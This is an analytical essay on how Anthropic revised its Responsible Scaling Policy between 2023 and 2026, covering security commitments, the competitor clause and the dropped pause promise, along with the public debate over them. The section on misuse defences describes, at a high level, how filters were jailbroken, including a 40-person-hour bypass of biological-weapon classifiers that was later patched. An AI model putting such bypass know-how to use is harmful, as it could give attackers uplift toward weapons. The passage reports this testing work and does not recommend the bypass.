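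In the May revision, Anthropic therefore chose the version it could meet. This suggests that the change was more than a clarification, especially since Anthropic had made nonbinding plans in October 2024 to remove persistent high-privilege access to the weights and to have outside testers simulate insider attacks. It doesn't prove that Anthropic breached its policy, because the company may never have needed to meet the more demanding version.

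### Are a cloud provider's staff "insiders"?

In November 2025 the new footnote caused another dispute. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, pointed out that Anthropic runs Claude in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a corporate espionage team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The policy listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers that Anthropic had to stop, and Habryka didn't think Anthropic could stop a team with that much access.

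Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He then said in a brief email that the May update addressed Habryka's concerns. Karnofsky also said the update put this threat out of scope, and doubted that such teams existed or that executives would approve the theft.

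That answer works only if the cloud companies' staff count as insiders. Habryka thought counting them would expand the excluded group from the 50–100 people most readers had imagined to perhaps 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky supported the broader reading with a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, but didn't believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights.

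Karnofsky later explained that he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves. The footnote referred to access to *systems that process* the weights, and he wasn't sure why, even after asking around. He had joined Anthropic to work mainly on the RSP, so it is a bad sign that he couldn't explain which people the security standard excluded.

Habryka's reading fitted the text better, because Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" and the policy dealt with partners' data centres under a separate heading. Karnofsky's narrower definition also weakened his defence. Most data centre staff have no authorised access to the weights, so under that definition the standard would still have to stop them.

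It is less clear that Anthropic was in breach. Habryka inferred the weaknesses from normal data-centre practice, and Clinton wouldn't discuss specific partners. Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year. He didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless, and was more concerned with whether the policy meant anything. Karnofsky agreed to push for clearer wording, but concluded that such detailed commitments were probably a bad idea.

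### Security against states

Habryka was already arguing in that thread that Anthropic's security commitments had long been "unrealistically aggressive". He mainly criticized the ASL-4 goal of stopping theft by states.

In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka recalled telling people online and at many events that Anthropic couldn't meet this requirement and would change it before it had to. He based this prediction on his amateur background in computer security and on the field's record, in which attackers have had the advantage for decades and practically no large IT project has kept determined states out.

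According to Habryka, Anthropic employees told him that they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't get it. Many of them suggested that he lacked the expertise to judge and should defer to Clinton, who they said believed the company was on track. This is Habryka's recollection of private conversations, and his account of Clinton's view is second-hand. Anthropic also expressed confidence publicly in version 2.2 of the policy, where it called its required safeguards, including ASL-4 security, "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

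In February 2026, Karnofsky conceded that Anthropic couldn't have such security ready in time without something like a pause. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing it within two years. Karnofsky cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which had found its highest level of security "currently not possible". That level is meant to stop attacks by the most capable states, but Anthropic had never specified how determined a state its ASL-4 security would have to stop.

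Anthropic could have followed the requirement by pausing, as the old policy prescribed when safeguards weren't ready, but that was incompatible with staying at the frontier, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic should do. He also said that when he was promoting RSPs in 2023, he already considered this kind of security unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon. He supported the goal anyway because he expected companies to start working towards it and "figure something out" if time ran short.

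One commenter objected that the US government already uses Claude to process classified information, so Anthropic must be able to secure it to some extent. Others replied that the company also keeps the weights in many data centres connected to the internet, and that states have broken into classified networks before. One of them thought that moving the weights to properly protected servers would stop frontier training for months or years. In an earlier discussion of the May footnote, someone said that under strict security, researchers would work without internet access, and a randomly chosen colleague would inspect all their code and commands whenever they did anything unusual with the weights.

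Habryka thought the confident assurances had also led others to make bad plans. People told him that America had to beat China to powerful AI, and when he replied that China would steal the weights, they pointed to Anthropic's commitment to prevent that. A commenter familiar with AI security had never heard anyone in that field cite the RSP as a reason to pursue security that could withstand state attackers, and thought the RAND report had been more influential. Habryka answered that he meant people outside computer security, including leaders in effective altruism.

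Habryka was right about the difficulty and about how Anthropic would respond to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Habryka calling the old policy "obviously unworkable" and saying Anthropic should never have published it. Karnofsky used much the same difficulty to justify version 3.0.

### How much do the misuse defences achieve?

Karnofsky was more positive about the deployment safeguards, which he called a "partial success story". He believed that without something very much like the RSP, Anthropic's models would have been easier to jailbreak for the uses that most worried the company.

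He wrote that researchers had prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy, but that deploying them took a lot of coordination. Engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about false alarms, decide which customers to exempt, and make sure that cloud partners ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, but they knew from the policy that the company's leaders wanted this done. Publishing a report on the safeguards also helped, because employees who wanted to weaken them knew they would have to explain the change in the next update.

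Karnofsky helped run this effort, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but Greenblatt, one of the policy's critics, provides some support. In May 2025, Greenblatt thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have reached the ASL-3 threshold, and that they had much worse protections. Karnofsky was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort, or whether weaker protection across more subjects would have been better.

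Habryka objected to calling it a success. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he estimated that people could jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of work, a tiny fraction of the time needed to build a biological weapon. He granted that this much protection might satisfy the ASL-3 standard, but thought it would barely slow a serious attacker. He said he had thought about the subject for only about five hours.

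Habryka's estimate was for a jailbreak that works on one particular question. He accepted that universal jailbreaks were much harder to find, since otherwise someone would publish one and everyone could paste it in. The UK's AI Security Institute had developed one, but only after many months of work.

The distinction matters because a weapons project involves many questions. If it needed answers to 50 blocked questions and each took ten hours to jailbreak, the jailbreaks would take 500 hours. Another commenter pointed out that so many attempts would also make the attacker easier to catch through monitoring. Someone else asked how an attacker without expertise would tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Both difficulties are greatest for amateurs, the group that CBRN-3 was about. A skilled team could probably check the answers, and might have its own people working on jailbreaks.

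Habryka's main example was also weaker than he had thought. It involved a chemical weapon, and the classifiers didn't cover chemical weapons at the time. One of the researchers responsible apologised for having missed that restriction when first announcing the result. But the same researcher said the team had later found a way past the biological filters. It took about 40 person-hours and worked in a range of settings. The team reported the vulnerability, which was then patched.

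This is the most informative result in the thread, and it partly supports both sides. Forty hours of specialists' time isn't much of an obstacle for a well-organised group, and a method that works in many settings is close to the kind of jailbreak that Anthropic most wanted to prevent. But the people who found it were experienced testers, and nobody could keep using it after the fix. The researcher didn't know how likely it was that more such vulnerabilities existed. This evidence doesn't refute Karnofsky's claim that the policy improved the defences, but they look much better suited to stopping amateurs than serious attackers.

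Version 3.0 of the policy retains Anthropic's commitment to ASL-3 protections, and according to GovAI that commitment holds whatever competitors do. But The Next Web reported that Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters, so the classifiers' resistance to jailbreaks made no difference in those chats.

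## The October 2024 rewrite and the competitor clause

Anthropic could narrow its security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4 because it decides for itself when to change the RSP. It had used that power in October 2024 to rewrite the whole policy as version 2.0. The rewrite included a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without them.

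### How Anthropic amends the policy

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised that its board would approve any update after consulting the LTBT, and that it would note the update in the document before acting on it. The company expected most updates to be small, such as a new ASL or slightly different tests.

Version 2.0 kept those steps and also required Anthropic to publish the new text before it took effect and record "any differences" in a changelog. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has been able to publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect. None of these three versions sets a minimum notice period or gives outsiders a chance to comment first.

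The changelog should let readers see what Anthropic has changed, but the one for version 2.0 is incomplete. Anthropic described eleven changes there, calling them the most notable, and left out at least three important ones:

- It added the footnote about competitors.
- It pushed back the deadline for defining ASL-4.
- It dropped a promise to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause".

Readers had to compare the two documents themselves to find these differences. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for several later revisions, including versions 2.2 and 3.1, but its policy page lists none for 2.0.

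### What changed between versions 1.0 and 2.0

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing interval | Three months, or fourfold growth in effective computing power | Six months of accumulated improvements, or fourfold growth | Loosened |
| Safety margin | Sixfold | No set figure; informal forecasts | Loosened |
| Burden of proof | Stronger safeguards if a model sets off warning tests | Stronger safeguards unless Anthropic can show the model is well below the threshold | Tightened |
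| Autonomous replication | Triggers ASL-3 | Triggers more testing and preparation | Loosened |
| AI research ability | Part of a rough sketch of ASL-4 | A threshold that requires at least ASL-3 security | Tightened |
| Theft by states | Must cost them "significant expense" | Out of scope if they target Anthropic specifically | Loosened |
| ASL-4 | Define it before training an ASL-3 model | Test against "forthcoming" ASL-4 thresholds before deploying an ASL-3 model | Loosened |
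| Paying for a pause | Plan finances to support one | No such promise | Loosened |
| Outside checks | Audits suggested for ASL-4 | Roughly yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | Tightened |
| Competitors | Exception for an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower safeguards if a rival lacks them | Loosened |
| Amendments | Board approves after consulting the trust | Same, with named proposers and a changelog | Clarified |

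Anthropic said the three-month schedule had made teams spend time running tests often that they could have spent improving them. It dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet predict precisely how large a margin was needed, but it kept the fourfold interval that had depended on that margin. Under version 2.0, staff had to forecast informally whether a model would stay below the threshold until the next round of tests. If a model was only just below it, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow less than fourfold growth before the next round.

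The new burden of proof in version 2.0 was the most important tightening. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would stop training a model that set off a warning test, but it could then decide that the test had been "overly conservative", write a new one and resume training. Anthropic later gave Opus 4 its ASL-3 protections as a precaution under the new rule.

Anthropic withdrew its ASL-4 promise in two steps, which helps explain why the spokesperson who answered Obsolete in 2025 gave a different date for the withdrawal than Anthropic's changelog. In October 2024, Anthropic moved the deadline from training to deployment and stopped promising separate warning-sign tests for ASL-4, and five months later it dropped the rest of the promise.

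### Reactions on LessWrong

In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Stein-Perlman approved of several parts of the new text. He thought Anthropic's published, nonbinding plans for its ASL-3 safeguards looked good, and that a company should always publish such plans if it won't commit to specific measures. He also thought six months was a reasonable testing interval for the time being, though he expected it to become uncomfortable as models got closer to being dangerous.

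Stein-Perlman's broader complaint was that the policy failed the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that AI poses a catastrophic risk. A policy passes if it would still keep AI safe at a company run by such a sceptic. Version 2.0 described the case Anthropic had to make for its safeguards but left the details open. Stein-Perlman accepted this because exact measures are hard to specify in advance, but it meant a lot depended on who judged the case. He wrote that the procedure was little more than the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer deciding. He wanted strong outside audits.

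Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic replied that he knew of no outside body that could perform such an audit, and called the idea "a fabricated option rather than lack of ambition". He pointed out that Anthropic had committed to asking outside experts for feedback and was funding new evaluators. Stein-Perlman answered that Anthropic could give METR better access before releasing a model and let it publish what it found. Someone from METR said that its capacity was limited, but that companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle. The commenter suggested kinds of oversight that would need fewer resources, such as placing a METR employee inside a company to observe its processes.

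METR's side of this argument has held up better. Anthropic gave METR staff that sort of access in 2026, and they wrote a detailed, partly critical assessment. METR may have been less able to do such an assessment in 2024, but Anthropic could have tried a smaller version then.

Hubinger and Stein-Perlman also disagreed about the word "routinely". Anthropic had promised to check routinely whether six months had passed since its last full round of tests. Hubinger, who had worked on the rewrite, saw no difference between this and testing at least every six months. Stein-Perlman countered that if Anthropic checked every two months and one check fell at five and a half months, the next would come at seven and a half, and the full round would begin only then. He didn't expect Anthropic to exploit the gap, but he was annoyed that such wording made it hard for outsiders to state what the company had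 committed to.

Stein-Perlman later withdrew his most serious accusation. Version 1.0 put a model at ASL-3 if it could pass half of a set of autonomy tasks. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus, it described that score on five sample tasks as a "yellow line", an early warning set below the real threshold. Stein-Perlman thought the company had passed off the real threshold as a warning, and wrote that he would have called its account a lie if the staff he spoke to hadn't seemed genuinely confused. Hubinger disputed this. Another commenter then checked the documents and found that the threshold covered a general type of task and the five were examples of it, so Anthropic hadn't clearly changed its rule. Stein-Perlman apologised and corrected what he had said elsewhere.

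The same commenter still thought the five tasks made a poor early warning. A model that could do exactly half of all such tasks would pass two or fewer of any five about half the time, and so miss the yellow line despite having reached the threshold. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, which may have partly offset this. Careful readers couldn't agree on what the most precise threshold in version 1.0 meant, which weakens the complaint that version 2.0 replaced clear rules with vague ones.

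That complaint dominated the comments on the company's announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. One commenter wrote that stronger safeguards used to depend on specified tests and now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan". Kaplan, a co-founder, had just become the Responsible Scaling Officer. Another commenter replied that version 1.0 hadn't fully specified its tests either. This commenter read the new policy as requiring staff to first write a report arguing that a model was below the threshold, so Amodei and Kaplan could approve or reject the report but couldn't simply declare the model safe.

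The first commenter apologised for both errors but still thought the new triggers were less objective. Passing half of a set of tasks was at least a score, whereas the new decision came from an internal process that the document barely described. The commenter suspected that Anthropic had been "crudely eyeballing the risk" all along and was disappointed to see that written into policy. The reply was right about the procedure but understated the executives' role. They made the "ultimate determination", and the people writing the report worked for them.

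The person who defended the procedure had found another weakness. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance". It set no time limit on these measures and didn't say what would happen if the full standard proved unachievable. Version 1.0 had at least required a detailed post-mortem and a change of policy in a similar situation.

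Commenters also disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard had become vaguer. Under Stein-Perlman's post, one complained that Anthropic had abandoned specific measures and had never published the fuller list it promised in 2023. Greenblatt replied that the new standard was more precise about the most important things, which were the attackers Anthropic had to stop and how it should check that it could stop them. The critic was persuaded, and agreed that a company shouldn't commit to particular measures before it knew which would work best. But naming the attackers also weakened the standard in one respect, because Anthropic no longer had to make theft expensive for a state that targeted it.

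### The competitor clause

METR defines an RSP by comparing a developer's models with that developer's own protections, so the definition doesn't settle what the developer should do when somebody else builds a dangerous model first.

In a footnote to version 1.0 of the policy, published in 2023, Anthropic said it would measure the danger from its models against a baseline without other advanced AI systems, to avoid a "race to the bottom". If other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that didn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written the same year for a British government initiative, described the policy as something "we are unilaterally adopting" and the commitment to pause as perhaps its most notable part.

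Version 1.0 had an exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped. If AI would help in the defence, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

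The footnote in version 2.0 covers much more ordinary situations. It applies if another developer has passed a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add only a little risk, so the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would no longer have to consult any government before doing so, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

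Version 2.0 kept part of the old principle in its weapons threshold, for which Anthropic still compared its models with the online resources of 2023. A competitor's later model therefore couldn't make Claude look harmless. But under the new footnote, Anthropic could recognise that Claude was dangerous and still apply weaker safeguards because of what the competitor had done.

Stein-Perlman thought the idea was fine but wanted Anthropic to distinguish between two strategies. A company that stays behind the frontier can reasonably argue that it adds little risk. A company trying to win the race can't argue that, but might still be right to continue. If a reckless developer would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it won, and Anthropic would have a 4% chance, Anthropic could reduce the total risk by winning, even though most of the remaining risk would be its own. Stein-Perlman also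 wanted Anthropic to plan a much louder acknowledgement that would sound the alarm, for example by stating how many deaths per year the company expected to cause, and say that such risks were justified only because inaction was even more dangerous.

Anthropic included some of this in version 3.0, when it dropped its promise to meet its full safety standard alone. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but goes ahead partly because competitors pose that risk anyway, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. According to GovAI, the board and the trust must approve any decision that rests partly on this argument about competitors, but the policy requires their approval only when the argument plays "a major role".

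Appendix A of version 3.0 contains Anthropic's remaining commitments about competitors, two of which can require a delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined for now as models that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own safety is at least as good. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match it, but it doesn't have to delay to do so.

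### If a competitor gets there first

Suppose a competitor releases a model that gives novices real help with biological weapons and has almost no protections. Anthropic's next model will have the same ability within weeks, but its ASL-3 security won't be ready for another four months.

Under version 1.0, Anthropic would have to pause training until its security was ready, regardless of the competitor's model. The emergency exception wouldn't apply if the competitor were merely careless, especially if a more capable Claude would not help stop the competitor.

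Under version 2.0, Anthropic would still have to pause unless it found adequate interim measures, but it could probably invoke the footnote. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose lower safeguards, the board would approve them after consulting the trust, and Anthropic would publish the change and continue training. The footnote doesn't limit how far Anthropic could lower the safeguards or require it to restore them if the competitor improves. If the competitor had equivalent protections, the footnote wouldn't apply and Anthropic would have to wait.

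Version 3.0 is stricter than 2.0 about this ability, because Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections without making an exception for competitors. But suppose the competitor's model can double the pace of AI progress and Anthropic's soon will too. One commitment that could require a delay doesn't apply because Anthropic is not in the lead, and the other doesn't apply if even one competitor lacks a strong safety argument. Anthropic could then continue, although the trust could block it if its justification depended largely on the competitor, which the trust could not do under version 2.0.

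Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might remove key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. This is a fair description of version 2.0 but not of version 1.0, which allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. A footnote in version 1.0 also rejected the excuse that competitors' models were dangerous too.

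"Loosening" is an accurate word for the competitor clause in the October 2024 footnote, though one could argue that the footnote made no practical difference because the board could already amend the policy for any reason. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would have contradicted a principle it had published if it had lowered its safeguards to keep up with a competitor, while version 2.0 permitted this.

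It is also mostly accurate for version 2.0 as a whole, with the burden of proof as the main exception. The rewrite made Anthropic more likely to conclude that a model needed stronger safeguards, but also gave it more ways to avoid pausing if those safeguards weren't ready.

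## February 2026: the promise to pause is withdrawn

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the RSP and withdrew its promise to stop training or deploying models when it lacked adequate safeguards. The competitor clause had already given the company one exception to that promise, but a pause was still the default under version 2.2. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would normally continue training and deploying models and publish its assessment of the risk.

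Anthropic didn't use the word "pause" in its official announcement, so readers could have missed that it had withdrawn the promise. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky called the move away from implied promises of a unilateral pause the biggest change in the new version, and took significant responsibility for it.

### What Anthropic removed and what it added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

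Anthropic said in the announcement that it couldn't tell whether its models had passed some thresholds, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build the later safeguards alone. It considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It had left those levels largely undefined, so outsiders might not have noticed. Anthropic instead openly withdrew the promise to pause, which counts in its favour.

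| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards aren't ready | Don't train or deploy | Assess the risk, publish the reasoning and decide; delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Anthropic must have them | Anthropic recommends them for the whole industry |
| Effect of competitors | Start from a high standard, which Anthropic may lower if they lack one | Start from a lower standard, which Anthropic raises if they all have a high one or if it has a clear lead |
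| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards that Anthropic has to meet | Specific public goals that it may miss |

The specific goals are in the Frontier Safety Roadmap and include the security research and the search for jailbreaks that Anthropic also plans for models at the automated-research threshold. Another goal was to publish a "regulatory ladder", a set of proposed laws that become stricter as the risk grows. Anthropic may revise these goals, but says it will try not to lower them simply because it can't meet them.

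In its Risk Reports, Anthropic has to describe the threats it considered, the evidence about its models, the protections in place and the risk that remains. It must say so when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk. One LessWrong commenter noticed that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer don't have to act on that conclusion. They could approve a report that found the risks greater than the benefits and still release the model.

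### When Anthropic would still delay

Two promises to delay remain, both in the appendix on competitors, and they cover only models that can roughly double the pace of AI progress. The first applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is in the lead. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it writes, "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this." This duty ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second, similar promise applies if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument.

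In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky described these clauses as a way of signalling intentions and thought their benefits and drawbacks were both "pretty low". He wrote that Anthropic often can't find out how capable its competitors' unreleased models are, or how well the competitors protect them. This makes the first clause hard to trigger, because Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence about those models.

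Just over five weeks later, Anthropic added what it called a clarification in version 3.1, saying that these clauses don't stop it from pausing in other circumstances and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The company had always been free to pause, so the new sentence states an intention without creating a duty. Anthropic kept it in version 3.4. In November 2026, Amodei disclosed a training delay of at least six weeks, which suggests that the intention was real, although the old policy might have required a far longer pause.

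GovAI also noticed that Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever competitors do, but no longer says what would happen if it couldn't. The policy doesn't require a pause, though that would be the obvious answer.

A commenter on Karnofsky's post asked whether this meant Anthropic would go ahead regardless of the risk. Someone who appeared to work there replied that the company might well pause if it thought a pause would help, though this wasn't very likely. The same person didn't expect any AI company to pause only because a policy like version 1.0 required it to. If that is right, the old promise could never have made Anthropic pause against its leaders' wishes, as many of the promise's supporters wanted.

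### Do impossible requirements distort judgement?

Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025. He thought the old policy was badly designed and was already doing harm. He said the reason for the change wasn't that Anthropic's models had become very dangerous, or that the company had only just lost hope of regulation.

He thought the policy had harmed risk assessment, where he had felt strong pressure to find that models were below the thresholds. He thought it had also harmed planning, because he saw no plausible way to meet the ASL-4 security standard in time without something like a pause. Staff could attempt "Hail Marys", which would probably waste a lot of effort, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. They no longer had the urgency that had helped the company reach ASL-3.

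The LessWrong user aysja drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that if the prospect of a pause tempted Anthropic to understate risk, its ability to govern itself was in serious doubt. Anthropic had responded by removing the promise to pause, but aysja expected the temptation to remain because the conflict between safety and commercial success would only grow. Karnofsky replied that he meant ordinary psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake. He said the pressure didn't come from executives, and he didn't think it showed a failure of governance.

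That reply doesn't go far enough. Bias can affect a risk assessment even if no executive asked for it, and under the old policy the people who felt the pressure helped decide whether the company had to stop.

Later events partly support both of them. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its automated-research threshold, which under version 2.2 would probably have required ASL-4 security. It may have found this easier to say because the consequences were now mild, as Karnofsky had predicted. But the pressure hadn't disappeared, because in August the company's public statement had left out how close its private estimate of AI's effect on its research was to a factor of two.

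aysja had a second objection. Karnofsky's "grey zone", in which nobody can show that the risk is either low or high, makes it hard to persuade governments, but it also makes it hard for any company to know that it is acting safely. aysja thought Anthropic was responding to a more dangerous situation than the one it had expected in 2023 by promising less. Karnofsky agreed that political will was worse than he had hoped, but thought the technical picture was somewhat better, and he didn't accept that a more flexible policy was a more reckless one.

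Anthropic did change how it treats uncertainty. Under version 2.2, if the company couldn't rule out that a model had reached a threshold, it had to apply the stronger safeguards. For the most capable models, version 3.0 places that burden of proof mainly in its recommendations to the industry. Anthropic has to report its uncertainty but seldom has to stop because of it.

### Would a lone pause help anyone?

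Karnofsky also argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably backfire. He thought some companies not far behind would see it as an opportunity, and that it could make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" while making it easier for competitors to raise money and recruit. If governments ever organised a slowdown, he thought the leading company would be the most credible one to propose it, just as a chess player who is winning can most credibly offer a draw.

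He could imagine circumstances in which Anthropic would be right to pause alone, and had a private document describing them. But those circumstances depended on the politics of the moment and on what evidence Anthropic could show people, so he didn't think he could turn them into a good rule in advance. Habryka asked him to publish the document.

One commenter objected that Karnofsky was judging the promise at the wrong time. The commenter argued that everyone had known pausing mid-race would look like a bad idea, and that a commitment was supposed to influence other companies before they reached that point. The commenter compared it to nuclear deterrence, where retaliating after a first strike may help nobody, but a credible threat to retaliate can prevent the strike.

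One weakness of the comparison is that a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to hurt the attacker, whereas a company that pauses gives its careless competitors an advantage. A promise to pause could still have reassured competitors that preferred to slow down but feared being the only ones to do so. It couldn't have restrained a company that wanted to win regardless, and Karnofsky believed there was at least one. The commenter also wasn't sure that the promise would have worked, even if other companies had believed it.

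A commenter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* raised the more damaging objection that Karnofsky treated the lack of political will as a given, when Amodei had helped to cause it by dismissing the idea of a pause in several essays. The commenter wrote that if competition was forcing Anthropic to give up measures that were good for human survival, the company should be "screaming from the rooftops". One of the few commenters on the EA Forum copy of Karnofsky's post quoted this approvingly and accused Karnofsky of shirking responsibility for regulation, as Amodei had.

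Others pointed out that Anthropic had supported regulation, funded political groups that favoured it, tried out external audits, and opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. A critic went through a similar list and replied that none of it would prevent a company from training a dangerous model. GovAI's criticism was milder. GovAI argued that if the central problem is collective action, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should do more to get strong regulation, and that its efforts seemed to fall short of this.

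Karnofsky didn't have a good answer to this. His case against a lone pause is fairly strong if political will stays low, but Anthropic is one of the organisations best placed to raise that will. He wrote in his post that "We can't leave this up to the companies", and one reader was unhappy that such an important statement appeared in a single sentence two-thirds of the way through.

Mowshowitz objected more narrowly that version 3.0 lets Anthropic be the first to reach a threshold, whereas the old competitor clause applied only when another developer had reached one or was about to. He expected "you should see one of the other guys" to become an excuse for continuing at almost any level of danger.

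aysja similarly said that Anthropic now promised only to be as safe as the least safe company. That overstates the change, since the ASL-3 protections don't depend on competitors, and Anthropic must delay if it has a clear lead and no strong safety argument. But the description is about right for a close race between highly capable models. If even one competitor can't make a strong safety argument, the other promise to delay no longer applies.

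### Ambitious but achievable goals

Karnofsky thought a safety policy works best as a "forcing function" that makes a busy company do work it would otherwise postpone. He had learned from the jailbreak defences that this could succeed when the goal was difficult but possible. He compared it to a 5K race, which he would run faster if he were trying to beat his own record than if he were trying to set a world record.

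Karnofsky didn't think the threat of a pause had motivated employees much. He thought they had worked towards the old goals mainly because everyone knew that the company had announced them and that its leaders supported them. He said that if a team missed a Roadmap goal, the company would be embarrassed, its leaders would be annoyed, and performance reviews would reflect the failure. He admitted that people inside Anthropic disagreed about whether these pressures would be enough.

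Mowshowitz found a contradiction in Karnofsky's argument. The old policy relied for enforcement on people being angry if Anthropic broke its commitments, and Karnofsky now cited that anger as a reason to make fewer commitments. Mowshowitz thought public goals made a company substantially more likely to do the work, but would have little force once the company decided it no longer wanted to. He also worried that Anthropic would invest less in precautions if it never had to stop for lack of them.

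I think Mowshowitz has the stronger argument about demanding safeguards. The prospect of embarrassment can push a company to build a classifier or finish a report, but it is unlikely to outweigh several months of lost progress if the company believes it must stay at the frontier. Karnofsky may well be right about less demanding work, since a team can plan around a specific goal more easily than around an abstract standard it has no idea how to reach.

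Mowshowitz also thought the change conflicted with Karnofsky's views on regulation. If legislators prefer to require what companies have already committed to, then a company that commits to less leaves them less to require. But Karnofsky's claim was about what companies already do, and none had paused under an RSP.

One commenter compared Anthropic to someone who preaches veganism while eating meat, because it now recommends standards to the industry that it won't promise to follow. Karnofsky accepted that regulators might dismiss the recommendations as empty talk, and might also conclude that companies can't keep the risk low without regulation. He thought both conclusions were mostly true, and he didn't want to keep the old policy just to hide that.

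Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, liked the emphasis on public risk reporting but regretted the loss of clear thresholds for stopping development. He feared that without them there would be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger increases gradually and no single moment prompts anyone to raise the alarm.

### Was a voluntary pause ever a main aim?

Karnofsky said he had promoted RSPs in 2023 to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A substantial pause without government backing, he said, "was never a major part of the hope". METR's original text had suggested that developers include an escape clause allowing them to continue scaling if competitors' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and nothing else had worked. A company using the clause would have to tell its employees,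 its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

A commenter quoted a report on if-then commitments in which Karnofsky had written that companies would delay development "if needed" to get safeguards ready. The commenter thought it would be odd if this had carried an unstated exception, "unless others don't delay". Karnofsky pointed to a later passage in the same report that recommended escape clauses. Another reader suggested that Karnofsky had never wanted Anthropic to pause alone, but had thought it useful to include that promise in the policy because it would pressure the company to prepare.

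Karnofsky's account of his own views holds up reasonably well. Even Habryka said that Karnofsky, unlike other people at Anthropic, had been clear and consistent about this over the years. Karnofsky didn't work at Anthropic when it wrote the first policy, though, so his aims don't show what the company meant. The pause may not have been one of his main goals, but it was central to how Anthropic and some of its staff presented the RSP. Anthropic's 2023 statement for the British government had singled out the commitment to pause, and Hubinger had called RSPs "pauses done right".

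### Should Anthropic have waited?

Anthropic could have kept the promise until it was about to take effect, then invoked the competitor clause. Karnofsky didn't think this would have been obviously wrong. But employees would have had two incompatible plans to follow, and he doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anyone. He thought other companies would learn that they could drop a safety commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He also warned that the last possible moment might come fairly soon. It came less than nine months later, when Anthropic announced it had met the automated-research threshold.

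Mowshowitz, who was otherwise very critical, agreed about the timing. He thought that once Anthropic knew it wouldn't keep the promise, saying so in advance was more honest than quietly changing the policy just before a release.

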